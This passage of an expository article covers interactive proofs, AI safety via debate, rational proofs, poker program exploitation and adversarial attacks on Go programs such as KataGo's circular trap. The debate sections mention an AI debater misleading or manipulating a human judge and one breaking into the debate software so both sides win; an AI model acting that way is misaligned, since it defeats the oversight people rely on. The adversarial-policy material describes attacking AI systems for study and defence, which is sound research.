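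His chance of escaping detection is therefore 2/13 in the first round and, if that fails, 2/13 in the second, or about 28% in all. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a general upper bound of n·d/|F| on the chance of accepting a false sum, where n is the number of variables, d the degree of the polynomial and |F| the size of the field. Here the bound is 4/13, about 31%. With 60 variables, degree 2 and a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers, it is about 5 in 10¹⁷, and the checker receives only 60 short polynomials.

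Sums of this kind can count the solutions of a logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, and its sum over the four combinations of x and y is 3, the number of ways to make the formula true. Shamir's protocol for all of PSPACE applies sum-check recursively, as *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) explains.

### A few bits the prover cannot foresee

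The checker's only protection is that the prover does not know 5 and 7 in advance. A lying prover who knew she would draw 5 could send 2x² + 4. Its values at 0 and 1 add to 10, and its value at 5 is 2, the same as the true polynomial's. He could then answer truthfully for the rest of the exchange, and she would accept.

Each round resembles matching pennies with a 13-sided coin. The prover picks two safe numbers, and the checker needs her draw to miss both. Her two draws contain about seven and a half bits of randomness. She can announce each draw openly once he has sent his polynomial, and she sends him nothing else, as *The Round Complexity of Proofs in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2024) notes. The protocol is safe against a prover of any power, but only if the draws are truly random. A pseudorandom generator, by contrast, needs one-way functions and an opponent with limited time.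 If her draws followed a fixed rule, he could work out the whole conversation beforehand, and it would prove no more than a written document could.

### Two provers who contradict each other

A checker can also question two provers with opposite interests. One argues for "yes", the other for "no", and the checker knows that one of them is right but not which. Chen, McCauley and Singh distinguish these competitive games, called refereed games, from games in which the provers work as a team.

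Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that if two provers each send one message simultaneously, the checker can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, she can decide every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class. If her coin flips are public, the class shrinks back to PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games.

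Even without secrets, a rival makes the checker's task much simpler. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The checker asks her to split the count, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Her rival, Bob, points to the upper half, which has only 10. She splits that count, he again points to the false part, and after a few more rounds she has to claim that a single number, say 91, is prime. The checker finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. For numbers up to 2ⁿ this takes about n rounds, and the checker only adds, subtracts and tests one number.

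Apart from its small numbers, this example comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using such games to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system argue about an answer in ordinary language, a person decides which won, and training rewards the winner. They prove that, with ideal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE. Whether it works with people depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested case by case.

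Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, it sided with the honest one in 88.9% of cases. That figure depended on the liar having to name a false digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about debates conducted in words.

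### Human judgement as a black box

Sum-check, which uses a single AI system with no rival, cannot do the same job because the checker must evaluate a polynomial at points such as x = 5, even though x stands for true or false. She needs a formula to do this. No formula determines whether a person would find a contract clause acceptable, and the person cannot give a verdict at x = 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false when a computation can consult a black box such as this person's judgment. Debate still works because the judge needs the black box only for questions that someone can actually ask.

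The 2018 theorem allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In the 2023 protocol, Alice writes out every step of an argument that a person could in principle check in full, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than is needed to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

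People also disagree, so Alice must predict how often they will agree with her. In one example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because she expects three quarters of raters to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. But the proof's constants are so large that the protocol as written requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, even if errors in single judgements are not magnified in the final answer. A tighter analysis would probably show that far fewer are enough.

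The judge need not read much of the debate either. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a voter who hears only a few bits of a debate between two candidates can still decide every problem in PSPACE. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read when the judge uses no randomness. If Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which result Bob disputes and three more to check it.

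### Arguments whose flaw is hard to find

Bob may know that Alice's argument contains a false step but be unable to find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that the number is not prime, but these tests do not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments with debates.

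In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's task from finding the flaw to giving a probability for each of Alice's claims. Alice then chooses the claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward is proportional to the size of his error.

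If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, and together these estimates imply that the whole argument fails. Alice will almost certainly pick a true claim, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, it is off by about 0.01. By the theorem, Bob can always find estimates whose errors Alice cannot profit from, using a limited multiple of her computing power. The multiple grows as 2³ᑫ for q claims per round, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

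This has a drawback for an honest Alice. If her argument needs all ten claims to be true, Bob can express a little doubt about each, which makes the whole argument look doubtful even though each error is small. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities cannot overturn it. For example, the claim that most studies favour a drug is stable if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Long mathematical proofs are generally unstable, and the protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

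The original version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later fixed by changing the definition of stability. The corrected guarantee is weak in deep debates. For an argument with ten levels of claims that is as stable as the drug example, the bound implies roughly a million debates before training gets a useful signal.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that one AI system may be more able than the other and that neither has to be truthful. They return to a single prover and require that the final answer stay the same if a small share of the human judgements is wrong. The checker can then test a random sample of the judgements. If a prover must falsify more than 5% of them to change the answer, 90 random checks will miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. The protocols also need a way to stop the prover from changing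 the questions. No such method can work for every computation, because some answers depend on every judgement being right.

### Paying for a true answer

Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali proposed a different approach, rational proofs, in 2012. Their prover is selfish rather than hostile, and the checker pays him by a rule under which the truth earns the most. According to *Rational Proofs*, a lecture abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, one message stating the number is then enough for any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check.

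The payment rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier's scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened and gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports true probabilities. Its scores run from −2 to 0, but *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes that one can shift and scale them to avoid negative payments.

The statement "x or y" is true in three of the four possible cases. The prover states how many cases make it true, which implies a forecast q of the probability that it is true in a random case. The checker draws one case at random and tests it. She pays the prover 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the statement is true in that case and 1 − q² dollars if it is false.

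| Prover's answer | Forecast q | Payment if true | Payment if false | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | $0.9375 | $0.4375 | $0.8125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.75 |

The prover earns the most on average by telling the truth, and a false forecast reduces his average payment by the square of its error. The checker runs one test and never learns whether he lied. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018), she always adopts his answer.

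The checker therefore relies entirely on the prover's wish for the money, and the incentive can be tiny. With 20 variables there are about a million cases, and an answer that is off by one lowers the prover's expected payment by about a trillionth of a dollar. If a wrong answer were worth a cent to him for some other reason, he would give it. Sum-check, by contrast, protects the checker whatever the prover wants.

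### Conditions the checker must meet

The guarantees hold only if the checker follows every step. In sum-check, she must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise the liar could send a polynomial of degree 12 that matches the true one everywhere except at 0, where its value is 1 too high. Its values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 10, and he would escape detection at least 12 times out of 13.

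The checker may also be tempted to stop checking, as Alice was in the trust game. *It Takes Two* (2024), a paper on blockchain verification, proves that if the prover is always honest, a checker who bears the cost of checking does better by reporting success without doing it.

The question also needs an exact definition. A prover can convince a checker that a program produces a certain output, but no protocol can show that the program does what its owner wanted unless someone has written that down precisely. Debate relaxes this requirement by relying on a human judge, whose weaknesses can then affect the result.

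The error bounds cover only what the prover can achieve through the messages the rules allow. In sum-check those messages are a few numbers, which leave him little room for anything else, but a debater that argues in words might persuade the judge of something false. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may favour arguments for what they already believe, and suggest short statements so that the opponent can expose manipulation before it succeeds. They also consider a debater that breaks into the software running the debate and makes both sides win every time, so that neither has a reason to expose the other.

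## Poker programs: equilibrium play and exploitation

In a zero-sum game, a strong player can profit from a weak one in two ways. He can play an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, but then he gains only from the mistakes she makes on her own. Or he can play exploitatively, by modeling how she plays and choosing the strategy that earns most against that model. This usually earns more, but he can lose if the model is wrong or she changes her play.

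Suppose the weaker player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1. Equilibrium play, which chooses each move a third of the time, earns 0 against her, as it does against everyone. If the stronger player always plays paper, he wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, so he earns 0.1 a round. But if she notices and switches to scissors, he loses 1 a round. He can compromise by playing paper with probability q and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. That earns 0.1q a round against her present habits and loses q a round if she switches to scissors, so he risks losing ten times what he hopes to gain.

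He also has to notice her habit first. Even a player who chooses each move with equal probability will play rock more than 40% or less than 27% of the time in about one in twenty 200-round matches, so he needs at least 200 rounds to be reasonably sure.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than the value of the game a perfect opponent could win against it. It is 0 for the equilibrium strategy, q for the compromise and 1 for always playing paper. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes a program that models its opponents, uses this measure for the trade-off between safety and exploitation.

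Equilibrium play earns nothing on average in rock-paper-scissors because every move does equally well against it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A frequency mistake is choosing a sound action too often or too rarely, and it loses nothing against an equilibrium player. An expected-value mistake is choosing an action that loses money even against that player, such as folding a very strong hand in poker. Rock-paper-scissors allows only frequency mistakes. Poker players make both kinds, so an equilibrium program can win a lot of money from them without knowing anything about them.

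### Three programs that beat people

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player wins by holding the best hand at the end or by getting everyone else to fold. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes, and researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Professionals often aim to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player.

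| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Average win per hand | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two players, fixed bet sizes | Website visitors | 3,564,094 | 169.9 mbb | 95% interval of ±5.2 |
| Libratus (2017) | Two players, no limit on bets | Four professionals | 120,000 | 147 mbb | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six players, no limit on bets | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 mbb | p = 0.028 |
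| Pluribus (2019) | Six players, no limit on bets | One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 mbb | p = 0.014 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the program had no real advantage.

All three programs learned by playing against themselves, using counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision point, the program runs a no-regret learning rule that tracks a separate regret for each action and favours the actions with the highest regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

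Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, uses a version of counterfactual regret minimization that never lets an action's regret fall below zero, so an action that once looked bad is played again as soon as it does well. According to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, the computation covered about 14 trillion decision points and took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. The resulting strategy is exploitable for 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

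To judge whether Cepheus's exploitability is small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds, so it moves the lifetime average by about 0.64 mbb. An opponent with a true advantage of 1 mbb per hand would still have roughly one chance in twenty of finishing behind. Because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from an exact solution, they call the game essentially solved.

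The games on the website are weaker evidence about strong players because most visitors did not finish even one 100-hand match. Bowling and colleagues therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They used half of each player's hands to sort the players into five groups and measured results on the other half, so that lucky players would not count as skilled. The best group still lost 87 mbb a hand. The claim that Cepheus is nearly unbeatable rests on the calculation of its exploitability, not on these games.

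Without fixed bet sizes, the two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game that treats similar bets and hands as identical. In the later rounds of a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Solving one situation separately is risky because the best play there depends on what the program would have done in others. Libratus therefore calculated the new strategy as if the opponent could choose, for each hand she might hold, between playing against it and taking the result she could expect against the blueprint. This forces the new strategy to be roughly as good as the blueprint against every hand.

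In January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in this form of poker for 20 days and beat each of them. The p-value in the table assumes that the hands were independent draws from the same distribution, which is not quite true because both sides changed their play during the match. Libratus won by a large enough margin that this probably makes little difference.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that, "to a first approximation", Libratus did not exploit its opponents, because doing so would have opened it to exploitation. Instead, it used their play to find gaps in its own strategy. Each day it noted which first-round bet sizes the four professionals used most and how far these were from the sizes in its blueprint strategy. Overnight, it computed equilibrium replies to some of these bet sizes, which worked against any opponent, and added them to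 the blueprint. For a few bet sizes, it used a riskier calculation that assumed the opponent would mostly choose that size, but it applied the result only if the opponent did.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on a single server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time. During play, it searched a few steps ahead and assumed that each player might then follow the blueprint or one of three versions of it, biased towards folding, calling or raising. Before playing its hand, it worked out how it would act with every hand it could hold, so that its bets did not reveal its cards.

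With six players, the method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and playing one would not guarantee safety. If each player computes a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not be an equilibrium. The evidence for Pluribus therefore comes from its results. Brown and Sandholm (2019) used a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck over 10,000 hands, but Pluribus's average win of 48 mbb a hand still had a standard error of 25. They tested only whether Pluribus was profitable, and a test that also allowed for a loss would have given a p-value of about 0.056. In the games against five copies of Pluribus, Darren Elias lost 40 mbb a hand and Chris Ferguson lost 25. Ferguson's loss had a standard error of 20, which is too large to rule out luck. The combined results against the two players are stronger evidence.

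The professionals facing Pluribus played under fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits and those of the program. Pluribus kept no record of its opponents' habits and used the same strategy against everyone. None of the three programs adjusted to an individual opponent's mistakes, unlike the chess engines tuned to human error. Brown and Sandholm explain that, outside small games, existing methods needed more hands than people do to learn an opponent's habits.

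### Why beating people does not show low exploitability

Bowling and colleagues measured how much earlier poker programs lost to Cepheus and how much a perfect opponent could have won from them:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb a hand) | Exploitability (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 9 | 37 |

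Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, yet a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb a hand from it, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win. Hyperborean 2009 did better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but removed the theoretical guarantee. Cepheus did not exploit these weaknesses because it plays the same way against everyone. Likewise, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every round to someone who always plays paper.

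Measuring a strategy's exploitability requires finding a best response to the whole strategy, using its probabilities at every decision point. This used to require a pass through the entire game. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues made this calculation feasible for the two-player game with fixed bet sizes.

Without fixed bet sizes, exploitability still cannot be calculated exactly. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that appeared at about the same time as Libratus, and uses a simpler attacker to get a lower bound. The attacker has access to a program's probabilities, works out which hands the program could hold and picks the best of a few actions, assuming that nobody will bet again. By this measure, programs from the main computer poker competition were four times as exploitable as folding every hand. Folding loses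 up to 750 mbb a hand on average, so these programs could have lost about three big blinds a hand. The same attacker lost over 350 mbb a hand to DeepStack. This is encouraging, but a better attacker might still find a weakness.

Brown and Sandholm could measure the exploitability of Libratus's methods only on smaller forms of poker. In one of these, when the opponent chose a bet size missing from the program's simplified version of the game, rounding the bet to a familiar size left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb a hand. Solving the new situation instead reduced this to 119 mbb, still more than twice the win rate a professional aims for. They also found that removing rarely used actions improved results against programs that don't adjust, but made the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable.

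Top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at first lost to AI programs, but later found such weaknesses and learned to beat them. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. The best Go programs can also lose to far weaker attackers.

### Restricted Nash response

A player who models his opponent can limit how much he relies on the model. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling described a way to do this in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). The player chooses a number p between 0 and 1 to represent his confidence in the model. He imagines a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play as she likes. Only she knows which case applies. His equilibrium strategy in this game is called a "restricted Nash response".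 *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives the formal definition. Algorithms that find ordinary equilibria can also find restricted Nash responses, so the method works in large games.

For the opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, the answer is simple enough to work out by hand:

| Confidence p | Strategy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/6 (83%) | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
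| Between 5/6 and 20/21 (95%) | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Above 20/21 | Always paper | 0.10 | 1 |

The middle strategy, the restricted Nash response, is better than mixing paper into equilibrium play. With q = 1/3, that mixture is equally exploitable but earns only 0.033, half as much. The restricted Nash response earns more because it takes the extra paper entirely from scissors, the worst move against someone who plays too much rock. It keeps rock at a third in case she switches to scissors.

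On a graph of gain against exploitability, these strategies are the corners of a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The first 0.33 of exploitability adds 0.067 to the gain, and the remaining 0.67 adds only another 0.033. Simple mixtures of playing paper and playing the equilibrium strategy form a straight line below the curve. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) explains that the method finds the best possible trade-off for any p.

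The choice of p also limits his exploitability relative to his gain. Equilibrium play would earn him at least 0 in the modified game, so his restricted Nash response must earn at least 0 too. This means p times his gain is at least (1 − p) times his exploitability, so his exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times his gain. He risks at most one unit for each unit gained at p = 1/2, and at most five at p = 5/6, which is the ratio in the middle row.

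In rock-paper-scissors, any p below 5/6 gives no gain. The trade-off is much better in poker. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested a faster version of the method in Leduc hold'em, a two-player game with a six-card deck. At p = 1/2, its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain. With suitable settings, it gained more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. But against opponents who already played close to optimally, the exploitability could exceed the gain, because there was little to win. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) likewise reports that, for some values of p, the original method greatly reduces exploitability while winning only slightly less.

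The difference probably comes from expected-value mistakes. A poker player who calls too often with weak hands already loses money to an equilibrium player, who can win more from her by changing his betting slightly, without becoming very exploitable himself.

One difficulty is computing time. The original method solves the whole game again whenever the model changes, which is impractical during play in a large game. Another is deception. The limit on exploitability applies to each hand, so an opponent who fakes a habit and then attacks the response, as Ahmadi and colleagues' pool shark would, can win that amount repeatedly until the deceived player notices.

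### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player can avoid this danger by limiting his total risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied strategies that exploit an opponent but still guarantee at least the value of the game on average. The player tracks the opponent's gifts, meaning the expected value she has lost through mistakes, and keeps his total risk within that amount.

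To see how this works, suppose a fourth move called "pass" is added to rock-paper-scissors, and it loses 1 to each of the other three. Passing is a mistake against an equilibrium player. In this example, the stronger player plays the equilibrium when his balance is 0 and always plays paper when it is at least 1:

| Round | Balance before | He plays | She plays | Change in balance | Balance after |
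|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Equilibrium | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Equilibrium | Pass | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Rock | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Equilibrium | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

Each change in his balance is the average payoff of his strategy against the move she made. When he tries to exploit her, the response that hurts him most, scissors in rounds four and five, only wins back what she lost earlier. His balance never falls below 0, so his expected total never falls below the value of the game.

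A player must count expected payoffs, not actual winnings. In the first round of rock-paper-scissors, his equilibrium strategy might happen to choose paper and beat his opponent's rock, but she has made no mistake. If he risked what he won by luck without also counting his unlucky losses, she could exploit him.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0 on average against every move, so an opponent gives nothing away by playing badly against it. A player can profit from an opponent's preference for rock only by risking a loss first. Safe exploitation is therefore impossible in this game, and possible only in games where an opponent can make mistakes that lose expected value against equilibrium play.

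Poker has many such mistakes, but they are often hard to see. If an opponent folds, her cards usually stay hidden, so the other player can't tell whether she gave up a good hand. To be safe, he has to assume that she did not. The balance then grows slowly because it leaves out the mistakes he never learns about.

The original guarantee also assumes that the player knows an exact equilibrium, which nobody does for the two-player no-limit game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces the value of the game with a lower floor, the worst result that the player's approximate strategy could suffer. The player may then exploit an opponent as long as he still guarantees himself at least that result. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues also argue that the traditional standard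 is too strict, because limits on computation make real strategies exploitable even when the player doesn't try to exploit anyone.

### Newer methods of exploitation

Several recent programs learn to recognise opponents' habits during play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that earned more than its baseline against every weak opponent in Leduc hold'em and in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. In Leduc hold'em, it gained most against reckless opponents, such as those who bet with almost any hand. It gained little against very cautious players, because even a perfect response to them earned little. The program lost slightly against an equilibrium strategy.

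When a player relies on a learned model of the opponent, his risk depends on errors in the model that he may not know about. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that calculates its risk without relying on the model. The agent uses the opponent's observed habits to propose restricted Nash responses, then calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each one in the original game and uses this figure to decide which to play. A wrong model can still lead it to choose an unhelpful strategy, but it has already calculated the worst-case loss. The calculation requires a game small enough to solve in full.

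*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) addresses the problem that an opponent's cards often stay hidden. A player can learn more about an opponent's habits by steering play towards hands in which the opponent has to show their cards, but this may cost money. The method chooses the strategy that reveals the most about a particular habit while keeping the player's worst-case result above a fixed floor, and it calculates how many hands the player will need. Because the floor applies to every test, the player can gather information before receiving any gifts from the opponent.

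These methods make exploitation safer, but their guarantees are easiest to establish in small games. In larger games, programs have to rely on limited search and approximate calculations, so the accuracy of a stated level of safety depends on the accuracy of the estimate used to calculate it.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models offer a recent test of how a weaker player fares against equilibrium play. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, had models play 5,000 hands each against the company's near-equilibrium program in the two-player game without bet limits. They corrected the results for luck. In a separate test, Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave models detailed written rules for choosing actions and had them play against GTO Wizard as well. Combining some of their results gives:

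| Player | Average result against GTO Wizard (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| Folding every hand | −646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion | −194 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | −80 |
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −57 |

GPT-4 lost more than a player who folds every hand would, while GPT-5.3 lost only a quarter as much as such a player. PokerSkill's rules cut the models' losses by 49–61% compared with a default prompt, though the rules alone do not make a strong player. These results come from different experiments, and some have wide margins of error, such as ±21 mbb for GPT-5.5.

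GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents, so the test detects only expected-value mistakes. The models could lose much more through frequency mistakes against an opponent who looked for them. When another player raised before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 raised again with only its very best hands and called with almost every other hand it played. An opponent who knew this could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 raised again. Provost and colleagues found that the models reasoned about the hand they held without considering the whole range of hands they might have held, and mixed their actions too little. They conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable, but did not measure by how much. GPT-5.3 also misread whether its two cards were of the same suit in about 2% of hands.

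A language model can also use the calculations of a stronger program. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes training a model to consult a poker solver during a hand. The model sends the solver the cards and the available actions, and gets back the recommended play, the chances of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold. A model that follows this advice exactly can play far better than it could by its own reasoning. To stay unpredictable, it must mix its actions in the proportions the solver recommends.

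## Go programs that lose to far weaker attackers

Researchers can calculate exactly how exploitable a poker program like Cepheus is, but Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for this. They can only look for an opponent that beats a program, and its results give a lower bound on how much a perfect opponent could win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It used much less computing power than the program it attacked, and beginners can beat the opponent.

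In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no draws.

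### KataGo and its attacker

The target was David Wu's KataGo, published in 2019 and then the strongest publicly available Go program. It had learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that it plays better than any person once it searches more than about 128 positions a move.

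The attacker trained against fixed versions of KataGo that did not adapt to it. It began with random play and a much smaller network, faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a set threshold. During its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which took less computation than simulating KataGo's search as well.

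The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while a move could still change the result, and this attacker lost every game.

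They trained a second attacker against the patched program. It needed about a million games and 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put the share at 10%, using a higher estimate for KataGo. The attacker searched only 600 positions a move, and it also beat KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
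|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have a margin of error of about 12 points. Search clearly helps KataGo, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions a move, went back to its last chance to win in each, and let it search a billion positions. It chose a losing move in all five games.

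The attacker does badly against people. A novice Go player on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### The circular trap

The attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In one typical game, KataGo searched 1,600 positions a move and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The game then went as follows:

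1. At move 20, the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead.
2. KataGo surrounded it, and its surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
3. From move 74, the attacker gradually placed its own stones around the outside of the ring.
4. At move 189, it closed the last way out. The ring could no longer escape, and KataGo had lost the game.

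Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert judged that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. The usual defence against this trap is to capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. But for most of such a game KataGo estimates its winning chances at above 99%, and the estimate often doesn't drop sharply until one move before the capture.

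Wu suggested that programs like KataGo misjudge the safety of groups that loop back and connect to themselves. Such groups are rare in ordinary play, where groups usually branch like a tree. Wang and colleagues found some support for Wu's explanation inside the network. When they changed a single stone to break the loop, a few channels in one late layer responded very differently, while the layers before it barely changed.

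The attacker also adapted to deeper search. KataGo's decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture when it searched little, and about eight moves before when it searched 10 million positions. With deeper search, KataGo therefore had to search further ahead to detect the danger.

### Playing the trap by hand

The Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap himself. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones. A professional with that advantage would win practically every game against any human or machine. He later beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions a move. Other people have since used the trap against several more programs.

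Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the trap. Finding it took a million games and a lot of computing, but a strong human player could then learn to use it from the game records alone.

### Patching the program

Developers may be able to fix each weakness once they know about it. Wu began training KataGo against the trap in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of its games against the original attacker even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

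Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched networks, adding about 50% to its original training. The attacker learned a slightly different version of the trap and won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's own, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The third was a Go program they built with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of points, which might make large rings hard to judge.

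New attackers beat all three:

| Defended program | New attacker | Positions the program searched | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | Circular trap | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Circular trap | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
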